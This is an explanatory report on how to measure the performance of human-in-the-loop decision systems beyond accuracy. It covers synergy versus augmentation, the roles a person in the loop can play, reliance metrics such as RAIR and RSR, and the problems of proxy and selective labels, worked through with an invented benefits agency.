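# Choosing performance measures for human-in-the-loop decision systems beyond accuracy

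## What is being compared, and what the person in the loop is for

In a human-in-the-loop system, an algorithm contributes to a decision that a person makes, approves or can change. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program before treating a patient works in such a system, as does a caseworker who signs off benefit claims that software has assessed. The alternative is an optimising algorithm, which picks the option that scores best on a stated objective, with no person deciding the case. Public agencies, hospitals and employers have to choose between the two, and researchers run experiments to inform the choice. The result of such an experiment depends on its outcome measure, the quantity used to judge which system did better. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the answer the study treats as correct. But organisations put people into decision processes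 for many reasons, only some of which concern accuracy.

### The three arrangements

A full comparison needs the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments and distinguishes augmentation from synergy. The combination shows augmentation if it outperforms the person alone, and synergy if it outperforms both the person alone and the algorithm alone.

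Two experiments by the same researchers, using the same design, show the difference between synergy and augmentation. In the first, which involved judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In the second, which involved classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81%, the algorithm alone 73%, and the two together 90%. The bird task shows synergy, because the combination did better than either alone. The hotel task shows only augmentation, because the combination did better than people alone but worse than the algorithm. If the researchers hadn't tested the algorithm alone on the hotel reviews, they would have seen a gain of 14 percentage points over people alone, but not that the algorithm alone was 4 points more accurate than the combination.

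Experiments often leave out a test of the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, collected 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences between two arrangements) from 420 papers, and only 171 of those came with such a test. Both reviews found augmentation on average but no synergy. Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as the 2024 review points out. An agency considering removing its caseworkers also needs to know how the AI performs alone compared with caseworkers using it.

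"The two together" can also mean very different things. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish arrangements mainly by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, like a caseworker who must sign every claim before it can proceed. If the decision takes effect anyway, the person is on the loop and works as a switch, like a supervisor who has an hour to veto a payment. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead grade arrangements by how much the person can contribute. In their route-planning example, a driver who can only take or ignore a single suggested route does trivial monitoring. A driver who chooses among several routes with labels such as "fastest" performs an endpoint action. A driver who starts from "I want to visit my sibling", answers a series of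 questions and ends up with advice to take the train is engaged in involved interaction.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the broadest definition, which counts anyone involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This includes switches, gates and people who merely rubber-stamp. The breadth suits a discussion of measures, because whether someone's involvement is "meaningful" should be tested in a study rather than assumed in the definition.

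### Whose decision, and whose aims

The decision-maker is the person in the loop, such as a caseworker, judge or doctor. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The organisation that chose the algorithm and set its objective may have aims that differ from those of the decision-maker.

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines an employment service where an algorithm predicts each job seeker's chances and recommends, say, a place on a training course, and a caseworker makes the final choice. If the service wants both to get more people into work and to improve the qualifications of certain groups, a caseworker who knows only about the first aim may apply a simple cut-off on employment chances and miss the second. The paper also proves that, even when caseworkers may depart from the recommendation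 in only a limited fraction of cases, the organisation can sometimes pick the wrong algorithm by ignoring what caseworkers will do with it. Testing the algorithm alone therefore may not show how well it will perform when caseworkers use it.

The framework's two key stakeholders are the organisation and the caseworker, not the job seeker. Job seekers may want to explain their side, learn why they did not get the course, or have a mistake in their file corrected. Counting how many people found work does not measure whether any of this happened.

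### Measures and what they stand for

An outcome measure is a number, and a construct is what researchers want that number to capture. If an agency gives claimants a five-question quiz about their refusal letter, the quiz score is the measure and their understanding of the refusal is the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms critics trace to computer systems come from a mismatch between the two.

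Validity is the degree to which a score reflects its construct. For example, the software for Universal Credit, the British benefits system, treated the wages a claimant received within a one-month window, starting with the claim, as their monthly income. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one window, and the system would then calculate the benefit from a monthly income of £2,000. That total was a correct sum of real payments, but it was not the claimant's monthly income.

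A measure is reliable if measuring the same thing again gives the same score. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. A perfectly reliable measure can still be invalid, as a quiz would be if it mostly tested reading speed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a measure that is valid in one setting is not automatically valid in another. A quiz that works well with university students may measure something else among claimants who read the letter in their second language.

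### An invented benefits agency

The calculations use an invented agency that decides 1,000 benefit claims, of which 600 are eligible and 400 are not. In System A, an algorithm decides each claim alone. In System B, a caseworker sees the same algorithm's recommendation and makes the decision.

| | System A: algorithm alone | System B: caseworker with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, granted | 540 | 570 |
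| Eligible, wrongly refused | 60 | 30 |
| Ineligible, refused | 360 | 310 |
| Ineligible, wrongly granted | 40 | 90 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 900 | 880 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |

System B shows no synergy on accuracy, because the algorithm alone scores higher. The agency has not tested caseworkers working alone, so it cannot tell whether the system shows augmentation. Later sections cover whether System A is better.

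### What the person might be there to do

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop. They call the list illustrative and note that one person often fills several roles at once, and that some roles have nothing to do with making the system more accurate or efficient. The roles below come from their list, but the measures attached to them are this report's inferences from what each role demands.

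The corrective role is the most obvious, and it comes in three kinds. One is error correction, in which the person catches the algorithm's factual mistakes. MIDAS is a cautionary case. Michigan's unemployment agency used this software to accuse people of fraud and begin taking their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93% in these cases. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud accusations were wrong. The large difference is weak evidence of the reviewers' skill because the two sets of cases may not have been alike, and the error rates don't measure how much real fraud each process missed.

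To measure error correction, researchers need the algorithm's output, the person's final decision and the right answer for every case. Totals are not enough, because the same total can result from different mixes of corrections and new errors. In the invented agency, System B has 30 fewer wrong refusals than System A. The caseworkers may have corrected 30 wrong refusals and added none, or they may have corrected 50 and wrongly refused 20 claimants whom the algorithm would have paid.

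Situational correction means adjusting a recommendation that is right in general but wrong for a particular person. For example, software may estimate a treatment's risk assuming that a blood transfusion is available, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. If researchers take their "correct" answers from the same records that the algorithm used, they will count a doctor's decision to allow for that refusal as an error. Measuring bias correction, the remaining kind, requires error rates for each group before and after the person's review, because overall accuracy can stay the same while a gap between groups closes or widens. Crootof and colleagues mention such a gap in facial recognition, which has been less accurate for Black women than for White men.

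A person in a resilience role is a backstop for when the system breaks down, like a pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot. Ordinary test cases contain few breakdowns, so evaluators have to stage them. The agency could feed its software a wage file in which every income appears twice, then record how long the caseworkers take to notice and how many wrong refusals go out in the meantime. Having enough time to react matters as much as skill. In sixteen known instances, Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before impact, which is too little time for a driver to be an effective backstop.

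The justificatory role consists in giving reasons, so that the decision subject can accept the outcome or work out how to fight it. Evaluating it requires measuring both whether people find the decision legitimate and whether the reasons are true, since either can hold without the other. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which perceived legitimacy fell as AI involvement rose, although the origin of the data mattered far more than who or what decided. A caseworker who cannot see how the algorithm reached its result may make up a soothing explanation afterwards, which would score well on a satisfaction survey even if it were false.

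The dignitary role rests on the view that a machine's decision about someone's life treats that person as an object. In the weaker version of the argument, the human in the loop does something for the person affected, such as listening or allowing a reply. Researchers can ask claimants whether they had the chance to speak and whether they felt respected, using questions from work on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made. In the stronger version, a human's mere presence shows respect. This is a claim of principle that outcome data will not settle, and it is hard to see what would measure it. Claimants might report feeling just as respected by a well-written automated letter, but a defender of the stronger version could answer that the agency had still wronged them.

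Accountability means that someone answers for the decision. Checking whether anybody took the blame is a poor measure of it, because that person may be a scapegoat. M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", an operator who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person can legitimately carry responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Most of these conditions can be checked, for example by finding out whether a caseworker can overturn a recommendation without permission, whether she sees the whole file, and how many minutes she has for each claim.

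Some people are in the loop as stand-ins, to show that something has been done about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that this is true of many humans in the loop today. *Humanwashing* (2026) identifies one cause: a rule that exempts systems in which a human plays some part gives organisations a reason to declare a human in the loop and do nothing more. A staffing record is enough to show that the agency has filled this role, but it is harder to find out whether a supposed corrector is really a stand-in. Planting claims with known errors and counting how many the caseworkers catch is a better test than measuring how often they overrule the algorithm, because a low overrule rate may only mean that the algorithm is good.

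In a friction role, the person is there to slow decisions down. For instance, a rule that a human must approve each trade would slow high-frequency trading. The measure is time per decision, together with the harm that the delay prevents. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues reversed the sign of completion times so that faster always counts as better. That is sensible for most work, but it counts the delay that a friction role is meant to create as a loss.

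A "warm body" role exists to preserve the person's own job. It can be measured by the number of jobs preserved, and perhaps by whether the remaining work is worth doing. People often defend this role by saying that it corrects errors, which is a good reason to measure the corrections separately. A tax adviser who enters a client's details and explains the result has an interface role. Completed claims and mistakes in the entered data would show how well the adviser performs it. Someone in this role may only appear to the client to be in the loop.

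| Role | Question | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective: errors | Does the person fix the algorithm's mistakes without adding new ones? | Algorithm's output, final decision and right answer, case by case |
| Corrective: situation | Does the person adapt the decision to facts the algorithm lacked? | Agreement with an answer key built from the full facts |
| Corrective: bias | Does review narrow gaps between groups? | Error rates by group, before and after review |
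| Resilience | Does the person limit the harm when the system fails? | Time to notice and harm done in staged failures |
| Justificatory | Does the decision subject get reasons that are usable and true? | Understanding, perceived legitimacy, match between stated and actual reasons |
| Dignitary | Does the process treat the subject as a person? | Chances to speak; reported respect (weaker version only) |
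| Accountability | Does the person who answers for the decision control it? | Authority, access to the file, time per case; who answered for past errors |
| Stand-in | Is someone there, and do they do anything more? | Staffing records; catches of planted errors |
| Friction | Does the delay prevent harm? | Time per decision; harm averted |
| Warm body | Does the job survive? | Posts kept; quality of the work |
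| Interface | Can people use the system? | Completed claims; data-entry mistakes |

### Why the purpose comes before the measure

Accuracy mainly tests the corrective role, and the overall figure misses much even of that. It may partly reflect the other roles, since a careful interface worker will also prevent some wrong decisions. But work in those roles can lower accuracy when time spent hearing a claimant out leaves less for checking the next file. The large reviews do not fill this gap. *AutoAnalysis* excluded papers that measured only people's subjective experience of working with a system, so it aggregates task performance.

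The role also determines what the person must be able to do, and therefore what counts as a fair test. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone who corrects errors has to be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them, but no power to alter them. A person who is there only to absorb liability may not need any power over the outcome. An experiment in which participants cannot override the algorithm therefore does not test error correction. Tschiatschek and colleagues say that a large fraction of research on algorithmic decision-making does not specify the human's precise role, for example whether the person has the power to influence the outcome.

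Wallach and colleagues recommend the same order for measurement in general, with an explicit definition of the concept coming before the instrument. Part of their reason is that this allows more people to take part. Many claimants could say what they think a caseworker is for, though few will argue about scoring rules. EDPS (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, likewise calls on organisations to define oversight clearly, document it properly and fit it to the context and the level of risk.

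Even when an organisation states why it keeps a person in the loop, it may have several purposes, and these can conflict. It may knowingly give up some accuracy for the sake of dignity, or describe the person's role as quality control when they are there to take the blame. An organisation with mixed purposes needs more than one measure. The invented agency has so far counted right and wrong decisions, which helps it assess whether its caseworkers correct errors. If it employs them to explain refusals to claimants, it has not yet measured that work.

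## How comparison studies choose their outcome measures

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions record how well people did the task and what they thought of the AI. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) sorted the measures used in more than 80 papers, found mainly in conference proceedings from 2018 to 2021. Some measures concern the decision task, such as the share of correct decisions, and others concern the AI, such as how much people trust it. A measure is subjective if participants report it about themselves, for example by rating their confidence from 1 to 5, and objective if researchers observe it, for example by timing each decision.

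### What researchers record

| What the measure is about | Subjective examples | Objective examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task: efficacy | Self-rated accuracy, confidence in the decision | Accuracy, rates of each kind of error |
| Task: efficiency | None found | Time per decision, number of cases completed |
| Task: satisfaction and mental demand | Frustration, effort, workload | Number of words of feedback (one paper) |
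| AI: understanding | Self-rated understanding | Predicting what the AI will say about a new case, quizzes |
| AI: trust and reliance | Self-rated trust, willingness to use the AI | Accepting the AI's advice, switching to it |
| AI: fairness | Perceived fairness | Bias in what participants decide |
| AI: satisfaction and usability | Helpfulness, ease of use | Time spent in the application (one paper) |

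Accuracy is the most common measure of the decision itself. Lai and colleagues found only objective measures of efficiency, and no studies that asked participants how efficient they felt. By contrast, nearly every study of fairness asked participants how fair the AI seemed, and only a few looked for bias in the participants' decisions.

Researchers also use the same word for different measurements. To measure trust, one team asks participants a single question, another uses a questionnaire with several, and another counts how often participants accept the AI's suggestions. Many teams write their own survey questions and do not publish them. Other researchers then cannot repeat the measurement or tell whether conflicting results on trust come from different attitudes or just different questions.

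Subjective and objective scores can also diverge. People may feel they understand a model and still be unable to predict its output. Lai and colleagues do not rank one kind of measure above the other. An agency that wants to know how caseworkers feel about new software has to ask them, but it would be a mistake to treat their answers as a record of how they use it.

Because the survey covers studies of decision-makers, its classes leave out much of what happens to decision subjects, such as whether a claimant could explain her circumstances or get a mistake corrected. Lai and colleagues end by urging researchers to consider what matters to the people a decision affects.

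### The choice of baseline

To find out whether people and AI do better together, researchers need to score people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same measure. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review included an experiment only if the paper reported all three scores on some quantitative measure, along with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. Their search for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the conditions. Those 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

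The condition excludes most measures of the decision-maker's experience, because an algorithm working alone has no workload or frustration to report. Measures of the decision subject's experience could meet it in principle, since claimants can rate a refusal whether a caseworker or a program issued it. In practice, the review combines measures of task performance, such as accuracy, error and quality.

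The experiments scored performance in different units. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ s

Here, s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the two groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate the difference. For groups of n₁ and n₂ participants, J is approximately 1 − 3 ÷ (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9).

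Suppose the invented agency runs a trial in which caseworkers record a decision on each of the 1,000 claims before they see the algorithm's recommendation. If 760 of these first decisions are right, caseworkers alone are 76% accurate, compared with 90% for the algorithm alone and 88% for the two together. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points and J is close to 1, the combination has a g of 1.2 against caseworkers alone and −0.2 against the algorithm alone. Both values come from the same final decisions, so the agency could truthfully report either a large improvement or a small loss, depending on which baseline it used.

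The experiments in the review show the same reversal on average. Compared with people alone, the combination had an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain by the usual conventions. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, it had an average g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), a small loss.

The choice of baseline matters most when the AI alone outperforms people alone. In experiments where it did, the combination gained 0.74 over people but lost 0.54 against the AI. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. The hotel-review and bird-picture experiments fit this pattern, with the AI better than people at the reviews and worse at the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

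The augmentation result deserves less confidence than the synergy result. Statistical checks found signs of publication bias in favour of experiments in which AI help improved people's performance, so the 0.64 may be too high, but they found no such signs for synergy. Effects varied widely around both averages. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation among the synergy effects, so an agency can't predict its own result from the average. The kind of task explains part of the rest. When people chose among fixed options, as caseworkers do, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

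The AI systems in these experiments are also old now. *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI, found the same pattern, but most of its evidence concerns only the easier comparison with people alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues object that many of the experiments they collected measure performance only by overall accuracy, which means different things in different settings and omits other important criteria. They want researchers to report completion time, financial cost and the practical consequences of different errors too. In reading X-rays or setting bail, a rare mistake can have extremely serious consequences, so it may be worth keeping people involved if they catch such mistakes, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. Accuracy also becomes harder to improve near its ceiling, so a rise from 97% to 99% may be a greater achievement than a rise from 70% to 72%. Some accuracy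 figures rest on very few cases. One experiment in the review used 500 images, but another used only 15, so each image accounted for almost 7 percentage points of accuracy.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A combined accuracy score does not show whether people corrected the algorithm or copied it. To find out, researchers measure appropriate reliance, which means following the algorithm's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it through people's behaviour. Twenty used a two-stage protocol, in which participants decide a case unaided, then see the algorithm's advice and can change their decision. Without the first decision, a researcher can't tell whether a participant gave way to the algorithm or already agreed with it.

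The agency's trial used this protocol. Its 1,000 claims divide as follows.

| Caseworker's first decision | Algorithm's advice | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 40 |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring reliance with two rates, which use only the cases where the person and the algorithm disagree at first. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns cases in which the first decision was wrong and the advice right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns cases in which the first decision was right and the advice wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept the right answer. For the agency:

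RAIR = 150 ÷ (150 + 50) = 75%

RSR = 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%

The caseworkers accepted three-quarters of the good corrections on offer, but they also abandoned half of the right decisions that the algorithm contradicted.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are simpler measures, and researchers can calculate them without knowing the first decision. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means failing to follow right advice:

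Over-reliance = wrong final decisions after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

Under-reliance = wrong final decisions after right advice ÷ all right advice = 50 ÷ 900 = 5.6%

The 70 cases of over-reliance include 40 in which the caseworker had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. She may not have relied on the algorithm at all in those cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's view of their own competence affects reliance, leaves such cases out of its measures of appropriate reliance for this reason.

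The formulas also vary between papers. Raees and Papangelis give a second version of over-reliance, which counts only the cases where people changed a right first decision to a wrong one and divides them by all cases of initial disagreement. For the agency, that is 30 ÷ 260, or 12%. The same caseworkers therefore have an over-reliance of 70% or 12%, depending on the formula, so a published figure means little unless the formula is given with it.

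Eight of the 22 studies report the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It is 92% in the agency's trial, but that doesn't show whether the caseworkers were right to agree.

Offices with very different habits can reach the same accuracy. Two hypothetical offices have the same first decisions and the same algorithm as the agency. Caseworkers in the first accept 90% of the good corrections but also every bad one, so they make 700 + 180 + 0 = 880 right decisions. Caseworkers in the second accept only 60% of the good corrections but reject every bad one, so they make 700 + 120 + 60 = 880. Both offices score 88%, like the agency, but the first needs practice in spotting bad advice, while the second needs better reasons to accept good advice.

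RAIR and RSR also help explain why augmentation is easier to achieve than synergy. If people keep their decision whenever the algorithm agrees with it, as in the table, the combination beats people alone when good advice corrects more decisions than bad advice makes wrong. It beats the algorithm alone when people catch more of the algorithm's errors than they add of their own. In the agency's trial, advice corrected 150 decisions and made 30 wrong, but the caseworkers caught only 30 of the algorithm's errors and added 50 of their own.

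Suppose that RAIR and RSR had the same value, r. The combination would beat caseworkers alone if r × 200 exceeded (1 − r) × 60, which requires r to be above 23%. It would beat the algorithm alone if r × 60 exceeded (1 − r) × 200, which requires r to be above 77%. Between 23% and 77%, the agency gets augmentation without synergy. This range widens as the algorithm is right in a larger share of the disagreements.

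Research on explanations shows why both rates matter. Explanations are supposed to help people judge the AI's advice, but *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, reports that Schemmer and colleagues found an effect on RAIR and no significant effect on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but worse at resisting wrong advice than no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR and 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss in RSR.

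A single rate of appropriate reliance can hide how often people follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an overall rate and also splits it by whether the AI was right. Adding explanations raised the overall rate by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain therefore isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

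RAIR and RSR require an agreed right answer, and they can rest on very few cases. In the agency's trial, the caseworker's first decision is right and the advice is wrong in only 6% of claims. A caseworker who handles 20 claims will see about one of these, and if she sees exactly one, her RSR can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers could plant more wrong advice, but participants would then work with a less accurate algorithm than the real one. The participants may also be unrepresentative, since 20 of the 22 studies tested novices.

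Researchers often ask people how much they trust the algorithm, which is much easier than measuring how much they rely on it. But trust is an attitude, and it can differ from reliance, which is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or may distrust it and still have to rely on it. Lai and colleagues note that workload, time pressure and self-confidence also influence whether people follow advice. For example, an overworked caseworker may approve every recommendation from software she considers poor.

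In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported a greater inclination to rely on the AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425), and the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Even with a perfect correlation, the ratings would not measure whether relying on the AI improved decisions, because following advice more often helps only when the advice is right.

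### Starting from principles

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed three principles for good decisions and then built measures for each. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should be able to judge how well they and the algorithm perform, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. They should also respond to the algorithm without bias as to race, gender and other sensitive attributes.

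They tested these principles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. There, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Another 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each participant saw 40 profiles and chose a risk between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10. Some had no help, while the rest saw an algorithm's prediction in one of five formats.

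For accuracy, Green and Chen scored each prediction with a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a borrower repays the loan, a prediction of 10% scores 0.99, a prediction of 50% scores 0.75, and a prediction of 100% scores 0. Unlike a simple count of right answers, this score penalises people more for being confidently wrong than for being unsure. (The usual Brier score leaves out the "1 −", so that lower is better.)

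They then calculated the gain from each format:

gain = (score with the format − score unaided) ÷ (score of the algorithm − score unaided)

A gain of 0 means people did no better than they would have unaided, and a gain of 1 means they matched the algorithm. When the algorithm is better than unaided people, as it was here, any positive gain is augmentation and a gain above 1 is synergy. The gain therefore measures performance against both baselines. In the bail task, unaided people scored 0.750 and the algorithm scored 0.803. With the best format, people scored 0.782, a gain of 0.60. The best gain in the loan task was 0.82, so no format in either task brought people up to the algorithm's level.

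To measure reliance, Green and Chen calculated how far each prediction moved towards the algorithm's:

influence = (prediction with the algorithm − prediction without it) ÷ (algorithm's prediction − prediction without it)

If someone would have estimated 30% alone, the algorithm predicts 50% and the person settles on 40%, the influence is 0.5. People who rely on the algorithm appropriately should be influenced more when its predictions are better. Across five formats and two tasks, this happened in only one of ten combinations. In three, people relied on the algorithm less as its predictions improved. Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's in any format. In some formats, those who rated the algorithm as more accurate had seen worse predictions from it, which is another reason not to use ratings in place of behaviour.

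To assess fairness, Green and Chen compared how much the algorithm influenced people's predictions about Black and White defendants. When they showed its prediction as a plain number, and that number was higher than people's unaided estimate, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for White defendants. This means that the same difference between the algorithm's prediction and the unaided estimate raised people's estimates much more when the defendant was Black. If they had measured only accuracy, they would have reported that almost every format worked.

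The most successful format asked people to predict the risk, then showed them the algorithm's prediction and let them revise their own. It produced the highest accuracy in both tasks and cut the racial gap in influence from 0.38 to 0.07. Researchers use the same two-stage protocol to measure RAIR and RSR, so taking these measurements can change how people behave. Caseworkers who normally see the recommendation straight away may do worse in their daily work than in a two-stage trial.

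The protocol can also inflate the baseline. The first predictions in this format, which people made before seeing the algorithm's prediction for the case, scored higher than those of people who never saw the algorithm's predictions (0.772 against 0.750 in the bail task). Apparently people learned from its predictions on earlier cases. If the agency's caseworkers learned in the same way, their 76% overstates how well they would do without the algorithm, and the trial understates how much the algorithm helps them.

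The participants were members of the public, and judges or loan officers might behave differently. Green and Chen also acknowledge that their three principles are incomplete. They note that procedural justice requires decisions to be correctable, but none of the principles covers whether a defendant could get a mistake corrected.

### Why researchers settle on accuracy

The available data often determine the measure. Many experiments ask participants whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year because a popular public dataset uses that cut-off, which Lai and colleagues call outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Green and Chen started with records of 151,461 defendants and kept 47,141, partly because they needed people who had been free before trial. Court records can't show whether someone in jail would have missed a hearing. In their loan task, Green and Chen could not check for racial bias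 because the data did not include race. Even a complete record may contain only a proxy, such as rearrest, for the outcome researchers care about.

Researchers also favour accuracy because accuracy figures are easy to compare and cheap to produce. Once a dataset contains the answers, scoring a thousand more decisions costs almost nothing. Interviewing claimants about their refusals or waiting for their appeals to finish takes far more time and money. Online participants are also easier to recruit than caseworkers, which encourages researchers to choose short tasks that anyone can do.

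Using existing labels can favour the algorithm, because developers often train it on the same kind of label. Green and Chen trained their bail model to predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss court, then scored both the model and the participants on that outcome. They tested on separate cases, so the model had not simply memorised the answers, but they were still comparing people with a program on the one task it was built to do. A judge may also consider whether detention would make a defendant lose his job or leave his children without care. Weighing these harms does not raise the judge's score on this test, and it lowers her score if it leads her away from the best prediction.

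People may also lose advantages in an experiment that they have at work. In the loan task, participants saw the same seven facts about each loan as the model. They could not phone the applicant or ask for another document. An experiment like this tests whether people can process the same information better than the algorithm, but much of the argument for human involvement is that people can find out more.

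The agency faces the same problem if its engineers trained System A to make as few wrong decisions as possible. In the trial, the caseworkers prevented 30 wrong refusals but added 50 wrong grants, a net increase of 20 errors. Whether that made the outcome worse depends on how serious each kind of error is. If the agency cares only about the number of errors, the training objective is the right measure and the algorithm did better. If the objective covers only part of what the agency wants, the agency should also score both systems on the parts the engineers left out.

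There are still good reasons to use a single shared measure. Vaccaro and colleagues could pool 106 experiments only because each reported comparable scores for all three arrangements, and they call for benchmark tasks and well-defined common metrics to improve later reviews. A shared measure also makes it harder to pick a convenient result. If a study compares two equally good systems on ten independent measures at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one measure will show a significant difference. An agency that had already decided whether to keep its caseworkers could publish only that result. Outsiders can also check accuracy against the files, whereas a friendlier letter might raise satisfaction without improving decisions.

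These are strong reasons to agree on measures in advance, but they don't require everyone to use only one. Lai and colleagues, who also want common metrics, warn that a widely used metric can shape a field, so researchers should keep checking whether it measures what matters. A sensible minimum is to report accuracy for the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, and to add a measure, chosen before anyone sees the results, for each further purpose.

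## What counts as a correct decision, and what each error costs

The invented agency's algorithm decided 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, and its caseworkers got 880 right. To conclude from these totals that the algorithm did better, we have to assume that the agency knows the right answer to every claim and that a wrong refusal is exactly as bad as a wrong grant. If either assumption is wrong, the caseworkers may have done better.

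### Labels that stand in for the right answer

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. Court files record only arrests and convictions, so researchers use one of these as a proxy label, a recorded event that stands in for the correct answer. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a paper on which facts a risk model should use, explains that the two can differ because people who behave the same way may face different chances of arrest depending on where they live.

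Suppose courts release 100 defendants in each of two neighbourhoods, and 30 in each commit a new crime. Police arrest 18 of the offenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and 9 in the other. An algorithm that predicted every arrest would score 100% against the arrest records, even though it would class 33 offenders as safe and rate one neighbourhood as twice as dangerous as the other. A judge who identified all 60 offenders would score only 83.5%, because 33 of her 200 predictions would not match the records.

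Researchers can choose a stricter label. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes models trained on convictions instead of arrests. A conviction requires strong evidence, so the people labelled as reoffenders almost certainly did reoffend. However, the label misses undetected crimes and crimes that never lead to a conviction. Using convictions deals with wrongful arrests but does much less about uneven policing, because courts mostly convict people whom the police have caught. If courts convict two-thirds of those arrested in each neighbourhood, the numbers become 12 and 6, and the first neighbourhood still looks twice as dangerous.

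A label can also record a fact when the decision calls for a judgement. *Judging facts, judging norms* gives the example of courts that use predictions of reoffending to make judgements about bail and sentencing. In the agency, whether a claimant missed her appointment is a fact, but whether she had a good reason is a judgement under a rule. If the answer key contains only the fact, a caseworker who excuses a claimant for being in hospital is marked wrong.

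The agency's own key could easily have this kind of fault. Suppose the auditors and the algorithm both check claims against a wage file that counts some people's pay twice. The auditors mark 30 eligible claimants as ineligible, and the algorithm refuses all 30. The caseworkers look at the payslips and pay them. Under the faulty key, the algorithm's 30 refusals count as correct and the caseworkers' 30 grants count as wrong. With a correct key, the algorithm's total falls from 900 to 870 and the caseworkers' rises from 880 to 910. Eleven such claims would have been enough to put the caseworkers ahead. The agency should worry most about mistakes that the key shares with the algorithm, because random mistakes would affect both systems about equally and so do far less damage.

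### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a perfect label is useless for cases where nobody can observe it. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where researchers learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released him. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because the judge chose them. Green and Chen discarded most of their court records partly for this reason.

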